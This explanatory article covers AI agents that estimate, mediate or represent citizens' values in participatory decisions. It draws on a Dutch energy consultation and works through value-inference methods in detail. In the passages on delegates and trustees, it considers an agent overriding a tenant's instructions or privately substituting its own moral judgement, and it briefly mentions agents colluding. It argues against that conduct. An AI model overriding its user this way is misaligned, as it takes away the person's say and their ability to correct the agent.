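# AI agents in collective decisions: how they should represent people's values and combine them

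## What is a hybrid human-AI participatory system?

A hybrid human-AI participatory system is a process of public or group decision-making in which people express their views and AI agents help to interpret, voice or combine them. An AI agent here is a program that carries out a task with some independence, such as reading a comment and asking its author a question about it. The participants are all the people whose views the process should include, whether they attend or someone else speaks for them.

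Hybrid systems respond to a problem of scale. A citizens' assembly of a few dozen people can question experts and argue for days, but no one else takes part. An online consultation can reach thousands of people, who typically spend about twenty minutes on it and never talk to each other. Itten and Mouter (2022), in *When Digital Mass Participation Meets Citizen Deliberation*, call these mini-publics and maxi-publics. A maxi-public also produces far more written comments than a council can read, and reading them is one of the jobs researchers would like to give AI.

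### The Súdwest-Fryslân consultation

Much of the research on such systems draws on one case in Súdwest-Fryslân, a large rural municipality in the north of the Netherlands. In 2020 it needed a plan to generate about half of its energy sustainably by 2030. Earlier wind projects had set residents against energy companies and the municipality. This time the municipality asked residents what they found important, using Participatory Value Evaluation (PVE), a method from Delft University of Technology. In a PVE, participants see online the decision a government faces, the options, and the arguments for and against each. They then divide a fixed number of points (in some versions a budget) among the options and explain their choices.

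Forty-five residents drafted the options at a one-day meeting in March 2020, with help from seven experts and seven moderators. The municipality had not considered one of their six options, energy storage. From 10 April to 17 May, residents aged 14 and over could divide 100 points among the six, and 1,376 of them (1.8%) did. (Itten and Mouter give 1,356 in places.) Of these, 876 wrote at least one reason for their choices, for a total of 3,229 reasons. Spruit and Mouter (2020), in *1376 inwoners van Súdwest-Fryslân over het toekomstige energiebeleid van hun gemeente*, reported the points as follows. The middle column adds up to more than 1,376 because of ties.

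| Option | Average points | People who gave it the most points | People who gave it nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The municipality takes the lead | 31.59 | 610 | 160 |
| Residents do it themselves | 23.36 | 405 | 275 |
| Large-scale generation in a few places | 16.17 | 209 | 380 |
| Focus on storage | 13.89 | 162 | 402 |
| The market decides | 9.93 | 128 | 611 |
| Become energy supplier of the Netherlands | 5.05 | 49 | 800 |

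A council could learn a good deal from this table alone. Participants wanted the municipality or the residents in charge, and most did not want to power the rest of the country. The columns of zeros also show a difference that the averages hide. Storage and the market are only four points apart on average, but one and a half times as many people gave the market zero points as gave storage zero.

The written reasons change how the results should be read. Almost half of the comments on the winning option dealt with leadership, but some people wanted advice and subsidies, others wanted supervision, and a few wanted the municipality to compel people. A council that took the option's 31.59 points as a mandate for any one of these would be guessing. Comments on the option of a few large sites cited the landscape both for and against it, since clustering turbines spares most of the countryside but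 spoils part of it. Many people also attached conditions without being asked, for instance that the market could play a part as long as local people did not suffer for it.

Fairness is the most instructive omission. Of the participants who described their worries, 14% feared an unfair division of benefits and burdens. One expected Friesland to get "the misery" and the cities in the west to get the money. Yet few people mentioned fairness when they explained how they had allocated their points, and Spruit and Mouter infer that participants saw none of the six options as fairer than the rest. If so, the points could not have revealed the concern however many people had taken part, because they reflect only what makes people prefer one option to another.

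For this reason, Spruit and Mouter insist that the exercise was a consultation, not a vote. A forum of twelve residents met three times to interpret the results. Their advice, published in Burgerforum Súdwest-Fryslân's *De energietransitie als ‘samenbeschikking’ van gemeente en Mienskip* (2020), endorses none of the six options by name. Instead, it gives the council five principles: protect residents' happiness, strengthen the self-determination of local communities, help people act together, divide benefits and burdens fairly, and plan for the distant future. The council adopted the advice in full on 29 September 2020, according to *De RES in Súdwest-Fryslân* (2021), published by VNG, the association of Dutch municipalities. The municipality then ruled out further wind turbines in the IJsselmeer, the lake on its western edge, and decided to buy part of an existing wind park so that some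 of the proceeds would return to the community.

The participants were not representative of the municipality. Only 26% were women, and 62% had a higher education, compared with 26% of people in the province. About 45% generated their own sustainable energy, while 13% of the municipality's households had solar panels. Spruit and Mouter recalculated the averages with weights for sex, age and education, and the results shifted by about two points at most. They lacked the data to do the same for interest in energy, which probably mattered more.

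No AI took part in any of this. Four people read the motivations and marked the values in them by hand. Computer scientists at Delft later used the marked texts to test how much of that work an agent could do.

### Values, preferences and reasons

A *value* is a general standard by which a person justifies choices. The four annotators settled on a list of 18, including cost-effectiveness, landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination. A *motivation* is the written reason that a participant gives for a choice. For example, one participant's motivation about the few large sites was that large-scale generation is the most efficient, which expresses the value of cost-effectiveness.

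A person's *value preferences* are the order or weight of importance they give to a set of values. Imagine two neighbours who each put 60 points on the few large sites. One ranks landscape above cost-effectiveness and would pay a higher energy bill to keep the horizon clear. The other ranks cost-effectiveness above landscape and likes large sites because they are cheap. If small installations on barn roofs became cheaper, the neighbours would disagree, and the council could not have predicted this from their points. Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) argue for looking at values on these grounds in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*. They also argue that value preferences tend to be stable over time, so knowing them can inform long-term policy and similar later decisions.

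A person's *value system* consists of these value preferences and the person's view of how each option serves each value. The second part matters because two residents can both put landscape first and still disagree about whether large sites protect it. Liscio and colleagues, however, use the term for the ranking alone and keep the rest in a separate table, the *value-option matrix*. It has a row for each value and a column for each option, with a 1 where the value is relevant to the option and a 0 where it is not. The matrix doesn't show whether an option helps or harms a value, so a resident who thinks large sites save the landscape and one who thinks they ruin it could both have a 1 in the same cell.

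*Aggregation* is any procedure that turns many individual views into one or a few collective results. Averaging the points was one such procedure, and the forum's three meetings were another. Both started from the same consultation, but averaging produced a ranking of options and the forum produced a set of principles. Averaging discards participants' reasons, while the forum kept them but relied on the judgement of twelve people. An organiser told Itten and Mouter that the forum was there to prevent a worse problem, because the report by itself left parties "too much room for cherry picking politically".

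### The three steps of value inference

*Value inference* means working out people's values from what they do and say. Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023), in *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, divide it into identification, estimation and aggregation, and argue that software cannot do any of the three alone. Their main reason is that people are often unaware of their own priorities until a concrete situation brings them out, so data on past behaviour may not contain them.

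Identification establishes which values are relevant to the decision. Psychologists have drawn up general lists of human values, but these tend to be too broad for a question about turbines and power lines. In Súdwest-Fryslân, people did all of this work. *Context-Specific Value Inference via Hybrid Intelligence* (Liscio, 2024) describes a method called Axies, in which language software guides human annotators through a large collection of comments and the annotators decide which values they see there. People still judge which values are relevant, but only a small group does so, and the residents who wrote the comments have no further say in what goes on the list.

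Estimation works out how each participant ranks the values on that list. The participant contributes a choice and a motivation. The program labels the values it detects in the motivation, combines them with the points and computes a ranking. When the points and the motivation seem to conflict, the agent is designed to ask the participant whether it has understood the motivation correctly. The participant may then correct the agent, or may notice a real inconsistency and reconsider. In Liscio and colleagues' experiment on the Frisian data, however, the agent never questioned residents, and the annotators' labels were used in place of their answers.

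Aggregation merges the individual rankings into one or more collective rankings. Computation is the smaller part of the problem, because people must first decide what makes a good compromise. A program can look for the ranking closest to the majority, or for the one that is least distant from the person who disagrees with it most, and these can differ. People may also decide that a divided population needs several collective rankings when a single one would represent nobody.

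Other texts divide the process differently. Liscio's thesis treats detecting values in text as a separate step, called classification, and places aggregation outside value inference.

*Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* illustrates the human side with an imaginary citizen, Amber, who takes part in an online debate about COVID-19 rules. Amber's agent notices that her estimated value system is far from that of society as a whole. The list of values may omit something she cares about (an identification error), or the agent may have misread her comments (an estimation error). Amber may also dispute that she differs from everyone else, in which case the aggregation needs to be checked. The agent can show her which values it found in her arguments and ask why she supported a particular proposal. If the estimate was right and Amber does hold an unusual view, nothing needs to be fixed.

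### Four roles for an AI agent

Amber can correct her agent because it reports to her. In other designs, someone else can correct the AI, or no one can. This is the biggest difference among the four roles that AI plays in collective decisions.

An **estimator** infers what a participant values and passes the result to people or to another program. The Delft software for the Frisian motivations is an example. Participants are best placed to correct the agent, since they know what they meant to say. They can do this only if the organisers show them their estimates and they find the time to check them.

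A **mediator**, such as Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, drafts shared statements from the views of people who take part directly. The participants can criticise or reject the drafts, but they do so as a group, so a participant whose view a draft distorts may find that everyone else is content with it.

A **representative** takes part in the decision on behalf of a particular person. On the platform Habermolt, for example, agents deliberate in their users' place. Only the person represented can tell whether the agent has spoken faithfully, and because they are absent from the discussion, they have to check the record afterwards or give instructions beforehand.

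A **simulation** generates views for people who never took part. In *Out of One, Many* (2023), Lisa Argyle and colleagues gave the language model GPT-3 short descriptions of American survey respondents and compared its answers with the respondents' own. A council could use the same technique to fill in answers for the 98% of residents who stayed away from a consultation like the Frisian one. Those residents couldn't correct the result, because they wouldn't know that a program had answered for them. Researchers can check the simulated averages against a survey, but this doesn't test whether each individual answer is right.

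Ordinary statistical weighting already does a little of this. Only 46 participants in Súdwest-Fryslân were under 25, and they gave an average of 13 points to supplying the Netherlands with energy. When Spruit and Mouter weighted the age groups by their share of the population, the overall average for that option rose from 5.0 to 6.4. This weighting assumes that the 46 resemble the young people who did not take part. Unlike simulated participants, though, the 46 were real residents, and anyone can read the reasons they wrote.

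### From software agents to language models

The idea of delegating part of democratic life to software is older than language models. In 2005, Giacomo Cabri, Luca Ferrari and Letizia Leonardi suggested using mobile agents, programs that move between networked computers and act for their users, to support e-democracy. In *Digital Processes and Democratic Theory* (2007), Martin Hilbert asked more broadly how digital technology could change the old choice between direct and representative democracy.

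The best-known version of the idea is "augmented democracy", which the physicist César Hidalgo proposed in a talk published in 2019. Under the proposal, every citizen could have a software twin, trained on data the citizen chose to supply, that would predict how the citizen would vote on each bill. A parliament could then have as many members as the country has citizens. Hidalgo did not specify how a program would infer a person's opinion on a bill they had never seen from their data.

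Language models offered a possible answer, since they can read a person's own words and apply them to a new text. In 2024 Jairo Gudiño, Umberto Grandi and Hidalgo trained such models on the policy choices of Brazilian participants and tested how well the models predicted choices left out of the training data. The same kind of model can also ask questions, draft a compromise or argue in someone's name. Designers therefore no longer need different software for each of the four roles, and they can turn an agent that estimates what a participant thinks into one that speaks for that participant by changing little more than its instructions.

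## Whose values should the agents represent?

Someone has to decide whose values an agent will represent. Seth Baum (2020) argues in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* that designers cannot avoid this decision by telling the agent to find out what society values and act on that, because society has no single view to find. What the agent finds depends on three earlier decisions: whose views count (*standing*), how the agent learns what those views are (*measurement*), and how it combines them (*aggregation*).

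Baum's example is a self-driving car that learns how fast to drive. Driving faster saves the passengers time but uses more energy, and Baum cites a study in which energy efficiency per mile varied by 13% depending on how the car was programmed. If the car learns only from its passengers, the other people who live with its pollution have no standing. A passenger who cares about the environment but likes to drive fast will teach the car to drive fast if it observes her driving, and to slow down if it asks her how she ought to drive. When many people mildly prefer speed and a few strongly object, the outcome depends on whether the car counts people or weighs how strongly they feel.

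The designer cannot hand these decisions to the agent. The agent could ask people who should have a say, but someone would first have to tell it which people to ask. Similarly, women in the United States first got the vote because men voted to give it to them. A designer who ignores these decisions still makes them, because methods for aligning AI often combine people's values implicitly, as Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik observe in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*.

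### Who has a say

Counting only the people who take part is easiest, and there is a decent argument for it, since they have agreed to the process and can object if an agent misreads them. But turnout is uneven, and organisers partly determine it, so this approach lets them influence whose views count. Men far outnumbered women in the Frisian consultation. In a field experiment with 6,066 people, by contrast, Groeneveld and Kraaij found in *Inclusivity in Online Platforms* that women and men joined an online platform equally often, while younger and older people joined less often. Among people aged 60 to 75, the wording of the invitation significantly affected whether they joined.

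Each further demand on participants shrinks the group. Of the 1,376 Frisian participants, 500 wrote no reasons, so an agent that infers values from written motivations has no data on more than a third of them. It can leave them out, but then people who find writing difficult may lose their say. Or it can guess their values from the points they gave each option, using the reasons other people gave for the same options. People who write more can also count for more. Participants could give a reason for every option they supported, so a tally of how often each value comes up could count one resident six times.

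Counting all residents or all citizens would remove the advantage of turning up. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) lists several ways to represent a population too large to ask individually. Organisers can draw a representative sample, as citizens' assemblies do. They can also let people elect representatives, or let each person pass their say to someone they trust, who may pass it on again. All of these methods need a list of members. A municipality has one, but its border is a poor guide to who will be affected by its decisions.

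The usual alternative is the *all-affected principle*, which holds that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. It is one of the main reasons for basing an AI system's ethics on people's views, since it seems unfair for designers to impose their own. But the principle is circular, because whom a decision affects depends on what is decided, and that depends on who has a say. Households in Amsterdam would have a stake if Súdwest-Fryslân became a major energy supplier, but would hardly notice if its residents generated their own power. The organisers had to decide who could take part before anyone knew which option would win. The philosopher Robert Goodin concluded in 2007 that the principle must cover everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which comes close to giving everybody a vote on everything.

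Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey proposed in 2010 that people should have power in proportion to their stake. This would stop Amsterdam from outvoting the village beside the turbines, but somebody would have to measure the stakes. It would also violate what voting theorists call anonymity, the rule that the result stays the same if two people swap ballots. A consultation can include outsiders more easily than an election can, because it can collect and publish their reasons without giving them any points.

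Some people affected by a decision cannot take part in it. About a quarter of the world's population is under 15, and elections leave them out. Baum thinks this may do little harm as long as their parents have a say, although parents do not share all their children's views. The interests of future generations are more likely to be neglected, because people tend to value future events less than present ones. Future generations can take part only through a proxy, a living person who tries to say what they would want. Conitzer and colleagues also suggest proxies for small children and animals.

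Designers who give a group a proxy must also decide how much weight that proxy gets. If every person represented counts equally, future people could vastly outnumber the living, and their proxy would then win every vote. Baum sees the same problem with giving standing to AI systems, since anyone could copy them in large numbers. In Wales, the Future Generations Commissioner advises public bodies on behalf of future people but cannot overrule them. According to VNG, the citizens' forum in Súdwest-Fryslân did something similar informally when it made "be future-oriented" one of its principles. An AI representative of future residents would fit best in an advisory role like the commissioner's, because those residents could never correct it if it misunderstood them, but people today could still judge its arguments.

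### Wishes, interests or principles

An agent that speaks for a living participant has more information to work from, but it needs to know what to be faithful to. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six possibilities. The table applies them to an imaginary tenant in the Frisian consultation. She tells her agent to give all her points to "residents do it themselves" because she doesn't want energy companies to profit. She hasn't realised that she would need her landlord's permission to install solar panels.

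| What the agent follows | What it would do for the tenant | Main difficulties, according to Gabriel |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Give all her points to "residents do it themselves" | Following words literally can defeat their purpose |
| Expressed intentions | Back whichever option best keeps energy companies out | Intentions can rest on mistakes or aim at harm |
| Revealed preferences | Back the cheapest option, because she has always chosen the cheapest supplier | The same behaviour fits many motives, and people get used to having little |
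| Informed preferences | Back what she would choose if she knew the rules for tenants | Someone has to correct her actual wishes, and informed people can still want harmful things |
| Interests | Back whatever gives her an affordable, warm home | What is good for her may be unfair to others |
| Moral values | Back a fair division of costs, even if she pays a little more | People disagree about morality and about who may settle it |

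Informed preferences seem like a sensible compromise because they respect the tenant's aims and correct only her mistakes, but nobody can observe them. A designer has to decide how much reflection to imagine, and whether the imagined person thinks alone or with others. More reflection can also lead to views people would reject. Baum's example is the philosopher David Benatar, who reasoned carefully and concluded that it is wrong to have children. Few people would want an agent to present that as their own considered wish. A consultation can get some of the benefit of informed preferences by telling the tenant about the landlord's permission and asking her again.

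Gabriel's own proposal is to let people direct AI within limits set by moral principles. Because people disagree about morality, Gabriel looks for principles that they could accept as fair and leaves aside which moral theory is true. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) takes a similar view of the task. Gabriel considers three ways to find such principles:

- **Existing agreement.** People may support the same principle for different reasons, as many do with human rights. But a review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines found that their shared terms, such as fairness, concealed real disagreement. Companies had written the largest share of them, and Africa and South America were among the regions with too little representation.
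- **Hypothetical agreement.** John Rawls asked what principles people would choose if they did not know their own beliefs or place in society. Gabriel thinks they would want AI to be safe and under human control, and might insist that it benefit the worst-off. Since the agreement is imaginary, though, no actual person has consented to anything.
- **Voting and discussion.** These give principles the endorsement of actual people, but somebody must first decide who votes, which is the problem of standing again.

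A participatory system needs at least a few moral principles, because some wishes should not count. A resident may want the turbines in a particular place because a family they dislike lives there, and a program that adds up preferences will count that wish too. The organisers can rule out such wishes in advance, for everyone. An agent that privately applies moral principles to its own user's wishes is much harder to justify. If a tenant's agent decides that a fair division of costs matters more than what she asked for, it no longer represents her. Fairness between residents is better left to the procedure that combines their views, which all of them can inspect.

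### Delegates and trustees

Political theorists have long had the same argument about human representatives. A *delegate* does what the voters ask, while a *trustee* does what he or she judges to be good for them. Edmund Burke defended the trustee's position in a 1774 speech to the voters of Bristol, who had just elected him to Parliament: "Your representative owes you, not his industry only, but his judgment." He later supported freer trade with Ireland and relief for Catholics, both unpopular there, and in 1780 he withdrew from the Bristol election because he was going to lose.

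In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), Hanna Pitkin argued that each model leaves out half of what representation means. Someone who only carries out orders is a tool, and someone who always ignores people's wishes is not representing them. On Pitkin's account, a representative acts in people's interest while remaining responsive to them. People's wishes and interests should normally agree, and when they don't, the representative owes the voters an explanation of why.

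A delegate agent would give the tenant's points to "residents do it themselves", as she asked. A trustee agent might give them to "the municipality takes the lead", reasoning that subsidies would help her more than panels she may not be allowed to install. An agent on Pitkin's model would explain the problem and ask what she wanted to do. If it could not reach her, it might depart from her instructions, but only for a reason it could defend to her afterwards.

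The case for trustees is weaker when agents can ask people what they want. Burke could not consult Bristol before every vote, while an agent can send a message in seconds. The conflict remains when a negotiation moves too fast for messages, when the tenant doesn't reply, or when she hears the agent's explanation and still insists on her choice. If she insists, the agent has a particular reason to obey her in a collective decision. Her points are such a small share of the total that overriding her would do almost nothing for her energy bill, but it would take away her say. Overriding thousands of tenants could change the result, but if their agents all ran on the same model, that model's assessment of what is good for tenants would have decided it.

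This argument fails for people who have no wishes the agent could follow. A proxy for small children or future residents has to be a trustee, which is another reason to limit its power.

### One agent each, or one system for everyone

Burke also told Bristol that a member of Parliament should serve the interest of the whole nation, not just one town. This is separate from whether to obey, because an agent could use its own judgement and still work only for the tenant. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) raises the same issue for AI, which is whether an assistant should consider only its user or also other people's preferences and well-being.

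Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, argue for agents that are loyal only to their users. They focus on shopping, search and social media, where they expect large platform companies to control most agents by default. They distinguish a representative, such as a lawyer, who acts for one side, from a go-between, such as a matchmaker, who moves between the sides. Their *agent advocate* is a representative that runs on the user's own device or in an encrypted private cloud, so the user can see what it does and control what data it collects.

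Their best argument is that a go-between with its own interests has power over two parties who can reach each other only through it. In a consultation, an agent that reads residents' comments for the municipality is a go-between, even if it tries to summarize them fairly. A council that wants wind turbines could benefit from a summary that plays down the objections. Few residents would have time to check the summary against thousands of comments, but an agent of their own could do it for them.

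Kapoor and colleagues concede that ensuring an agent's loyalty is "far from solved" and that a company that sells loyal agents may later change its mind. They also concede that advocates do nothing about problems that arise between many agents, such as collusion and failures of collective action. This last concession damages their case most when the decision is public. Every village might have a perfectly loyal agent that argues for putting the turbines somewhere else. People with better agents might also get more of what they want, and people without an agent would depend on the goodwill of the rest.

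Conitzer and colleagues would instead start with everyone an AI system will affect. They discuss chatbots, which developers usually train by asking people to compare a model's answers and then training the model to produce the kind they prefer. When the raters disagree, this procedure merges their views in a way that is hard to inspect, so they would add an explicit step for combining views. In one version, a program learns to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate an answer. The developers then generate a large sample of such characteristics to match the population, and combine the predicted ratings by a stated rule.

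A council could use this design to take account of people who never opened the website. Nobody would need an agent of their own, and anyone could see and criticise the rule for combining views. A single system also avoids conflict between agents with competing goals, which Conitzer and colleagues regard as a serious risk of using many agents.

The best reply is that nobody in such a simulated sample can object, and whoever runs the system decides who belongs to the population and what its members are likely to think. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, points out that a system can perform well and be transparent and still serve one group at the expense of another. For example, the communities most affected by crime-prediction software are the least able to get it corrected. A minority that keeps losing may also be unable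 to opt out of the decisions. Friends who disagree about dinner can go to two restaurants, to use Conitzer and colleagues' comparison, but a municipality cannot both build a wind park and leave the site empty.

The two designs can be combined because they suit different parts of a decision. A court, for example, has lawyers who represent each side and an impartial judge. Similarly, residents could use their own agents to state their views and check the official summary, while a common procedure with public rules combines those views. If a municipality cannot afford an agent for every resident, it can at least show residents what its system has concluded about them and let them correct it. Neither design helps people outside the process unless someone gives them standing and appoints a proxy.

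### Who writes the list of values

Both designs also depend on the categories used to record people's views. If the list of values omits the one a resident cares about, their view can be missing from the results even when they have full standing and an agent that represents them faithfully.

In the Frisian case, the annotators identified 18 values by studying psychologists' concepts and examples, then marking keywords in the motivations. Liscio and colleagues kept only the five that came up at least 250 times: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation, and self-determination. This was a reasonable way to keep a demonstration of their methods manageable, and the methods work with any number of values, but the five would be a poor basis for policy. The annotators applied the five labels 2,098 times to 3,229 motivations, so at least 1,131 motivations, over a third, contain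 none of the five. Some of these may express no value at all, but others must express one of the 13 omitted values.

Fairness is not among the five values, although the citizens' forum made it one of its principles. A resident might give all 100 points to a few large sites because paying the neighbours fair compensation would be easier there. An agent that went by those points would rank cost-effectiveness and landscape joint first, because other people mentioned those values most often in connection with large sites. Asking the resident to confirm the ranking would help only if the resident could answer "none of these".

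A cut-off based on frequency also works against small groups. If forty residents each mentioned the same value in six reasons, they would produce 240 mentions, too few for it to make the list. The cut-off could therefore exclude a concern that only a community of farmers or fishermen holds.

Using a standard list of values from psychology would make different consultations comparable, but no resident has agreed to it. A list drawn up by annotators would be closer to what people wrote, but it would still reflect a few readers' interpretation. Letting participants write the list themselves would make it more legitimate, but it would take up their time and probably produce many overlapping entries. It seems best to have annotators draft the list and let a group of residents change it before any agent starts estimating. Súdwest-Fryslân already trusted small groups of residents to draft the policy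 options and interpret the results. The organisers should also publish the share of motivations that fit nothing on the list. If that share is large, the council will know that the list needs more work.

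## How can an agent estimate what a person values?

People install solar panels to help the climate, to save money, or both. A few just copy their neighbours. An agent that sees only the panels can't tell these households apart, although they would react differently if electricity became cheap.

Psychologists estimate people's values with questionnaires. In a widely used one by Shalom Schwartz, respondents read 57 short descriptions of people, such as someone who finds it important to care for nature, and rate from 1 to 6 how much each person is like them. Three descriptions cover each of 19 values. The scores are easy to compare between people, but Liscio and colleagues note that critics find such questionnaires incomplete and insensitive to context. For example, Súdwest-Fryslân could not tell from a resident's high score for nature whether to cluster its turbines or spread them out.

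Economists often infer what people value from what they choose, an approach called revealed preference. Computer scientists use a version called inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes behaviour and searches for the goal that best explains it. Both approaches need an assumption about how well people pursue their goals. If a household could have saved more money by insulating its roof, either it cared about something besides money or it made a mistake, and the choice alone doesn't show which.

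### What behaviour cannot show

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that no amount of observation removes the need for such an assumption. They describe a person by two things: a reward function R, which records how much the person wants each outcome, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour, biases included. The behaviour π is the result:

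p(R) = π

An observer who knows π perfectly still has one equation with two unknowns. For any reward function at all, some planner produces the observed behaviour. (The proof takes one line, because a planner can simply ignore the reward and always output π.) At least three explanations therefore fit the household with the panels:

- It wants lower bills and plans sensibly.
- It wants higher bills and gets every decision exactly backwards.
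- It wants nothing and acts out of fixed habit.

Choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when several fit the evidence, doesn't work here. The habit explanation is among the simplest because it leaves out wants altogether, and the backwards explanation is about as simple as the sensible one because it only puts a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward. To choose among the explanations, an observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People rely on such assumptions whenever they guess each other's motives, and they mostly share them, which is why the backwards explanation sounds silly.

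An agent can estimate values despite this result, but its designers have to choose an assumption and should state it. *Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System* (Siebert, Liscio and colleagues, 2022) takes its assumption from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who holds that valuing is "deliberatively consequential", meaning that a person who values something treats it as a reason when deciding what to do. In the paper's example, Alice, who values online privacy, may still share a photo from her conference talk because recognition matters more to her on that occasion. But if privacy never plays any part in her thinking about what to share, she probably doesn't value it.

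From this they derive a working rule that if a participant's choices and written reasons suggest different values, the agent should believe the reasons. Writing a reason is also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's problem applies to it as much as to installing panels. The rule is an assumption about how people's words relate to their values, and evidence for it has to come from outside the consultation.

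### From points to a ranking

The simplest of the five methods that Siebert and colleagues compared ignores the reasons. Method C (for choices) needs only a participant's points and the value-option matrix. They filled in the matrix by counting: if at least 20 motivations from all participants together linked a value to an option, the cell got a 1. Liscio and colleagues later used this version:

| | Municipality leads | Residents do it | Market decides | Few large sites | Storage | Supply the country |
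|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nature and landscape | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Leadership | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cooperation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Self-determination | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The threshold is crude because both cells contain a 1, even though self-determination came up 305 times in connection with residents doing it themselves and exactly 20 times in connection with storage.

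Imagine a resident called Jelle who divides his 100 points over the six options, in the order of the table, as 10, 20, 30, 20, 0 and 20. Method C gives each value all the points that Jelle gave to the options marked with a 1 in its row. In matrix notation,

U = VO × C

where VO is the matrix, C is the column of points and U is the list of scores. Leadership, for example, gets 10 + 20 + 30 = 60. The five scores, from top to bottom, are 100, 70, 60, 80 and 30, so the agent concludes that Jelle ranks cost-effectiveness first, then cooperation, landscape, leadership and self-determination.

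Method C would have ranked cost-effectiveness first for anyone, however they divided the points, because the row for that value contains only ones. That value's score is therefore always 100, and another value can at most tie with it. As a result, the method cannot show that a resident cares more about the landscape than about money.

The method also gets little information from options that received no points. Participants could explain only the options to which they gave points, so those who gave the market none could not say why. If some of them distrusted energy companies, that distrust affects the estimate only through the options they chose instead.

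### Adding the written reasons

The other methods use the motivations, after human readers or a program have labeled the values in them. Suppose Jelle wrote only one motivation, saying he gave 30 points to the market because companies will take charge and get things done. An annotator would probably label that as leadership.

**Motivations only (M)** ranks values by how often a participant mentions them. Jelle mentioned only leadership, once, so leadership comes first and the other four values tie for second. The method doesn't use points, so a value mentioned for an option with 5 points counts as much as one mentioned for an option with 60.

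**Tie-breaking (TB)** starts from the choice-based ranking and uses the motivations only where two values have equal scores. Jelle's scores have no ties. But a resident who gave the first four options 30, 40, 10 and 20 points would have scores of 100, 90, 80, 80 and 70, with leadership and cooperation tied at 80. If one of that resident's motivations mentions cooperation and none mentions leadership, TB ranks cooperation higher.

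**Motivations over choices (MC)** corrects the matrix itself. Jelle gave leadership as his reason for choosing the market, but the agent had ranked cost-effectiveness, cooperation and landscape above leadership. The method treats these three values as irrelevant to that choice and sets their cells in the market column to 0 (the landscape cell was already 0). Cost-effectiveness and cooperation each lose 30 points. Cost-effectiveness now ties with landscape at 70, leadership rises to third with 60, cooperation falls from second to fourth with 50, and the remaining value is last with 30.

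Leadership rose only because cooperation fell, since MC can delete ones from the matrix but never adds any. If Jelle had given leadership as his reason for choosing storage, where its cell is 0, leadership would have gained no points. According to the text accompanying the published pseudocode, MC removes only values that none of the participant's motivations mention, but the pseudocode omits that check. If Jelle had named both leadership and cost-effectiveness as reasons for choosing the market, the pseudocode would have removed cost-effectiveness from that option because it ranked above leadership.

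**Conflicts between motivations (MO)** compares the reasons a participant gives for different options. Suppose Jelle had instead given leadership as his reason for assigning points to the municipality, and self-determination as his reason for assigning points to the residents. The first reason suggests that he ranks leadership above self-determination, and the second suggests the reverse. MO deletes the cells for self-determination under the municipality and leadership under the residents. Leadership drops from 60 to 40 and self-determination from 30 to 20, while the three values he never mentioned keep all their points. MO only deletes cells for values the participant named for another option, so when used alone it penalises the values people mention, which is hard to reconcile with Scheffler's premise.

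Siebert and colleagues also ran MO, MC and TB in that order. For Jelle, who gave a single motivation, this produces the same ranking as MC alone. Cost-effectiveness and landscape remain tied because he mentioned neither.

### How well the methods matched human readers

To test the methods, Siebert and colleagues asked two evaluators to read participants' points and motivations. The evaluators were familiar with the consultation but didn't know how the methods worked. For up to four pairs of values per participant, they judged which value mattered more to that person or whether the two mattered equally, and they could also answer "I do not know". They gave that answer in 281 of their 1,047 total comparisons.

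Both evaluators judged 269 of the same pairs and agreed on 122 (45%). Their kappa was 0.247, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The main results use only those 122 pairs. In the table below, the middle column shows the rankings for Jelle with his one motivation, and the last column shows the percentages from Liscio.

| Method | Jelle's values, most important first | Pairs matching both evaluators |
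|---|---|---|
| C | Cost-effectiveness, cooperation, landscape, leadership, self-determination | 27.0% |
| M | Leadership, then the other four tied | 68.9% |
| TB | Same as C | 44.3% |
| MC | Cost-effectiveness and landscape tied, then leadership, cooperation, self-determination | 59.8% |
| MO | Same as C | 22.1% |
| MO, MC and TB combined | Same as MC | 71.3% |

The combined method matched the evaluators 2.64 times as often as choices alone. (The 2022 paper reported 3.31 times. Its matrix also had an extra 1, for cooperation under the few large sites, although only 17 motivations made that link.) Reading the motivations clearly helps, but it is much less clear whether the points add anything. The combined method leads motivations alone by 87 pairs to 84, and against the second evaluator's answers alone, the two methods scored 50.9% and 50.5%.

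The researchers tested only pairs that the methods ranked differently, so these percentages are not accuracy rates for whole rankings. The comparison also favours methods that use the text, because the evaluators had read the same text. It shows which method best reproduces an informed reader's judgement, but the researchers did not ask the participants whether that judgement was right.

The choice of method affects what a council would conclude from the average rankings. Leadership ranks last of the five values when estimated from choices alone, though not significantly below self-determination, and first when estimated from motivations alone. The combined method ranks it fourth, with no significant gap to the values on either side. The two methods that did about equally well in the evaluation therefore give conflicting results on whether residents mainly want somebody to take charge, and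 122 pairs are too few to show which is right.

The combined method cannot correct the choice-based rankings of the 500 participants who wrote no reasons, so it returns them unchanged, with cost-effectiveness first or joint first. These participants would all appear to put money first because one row of the matrix happens to be full. A council could avoid this by reporting "unknown" for them. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (2026) already uses rankings from the best-performing method in this research to group residents who might want different policies.

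### Asking the most inconsistent participants first

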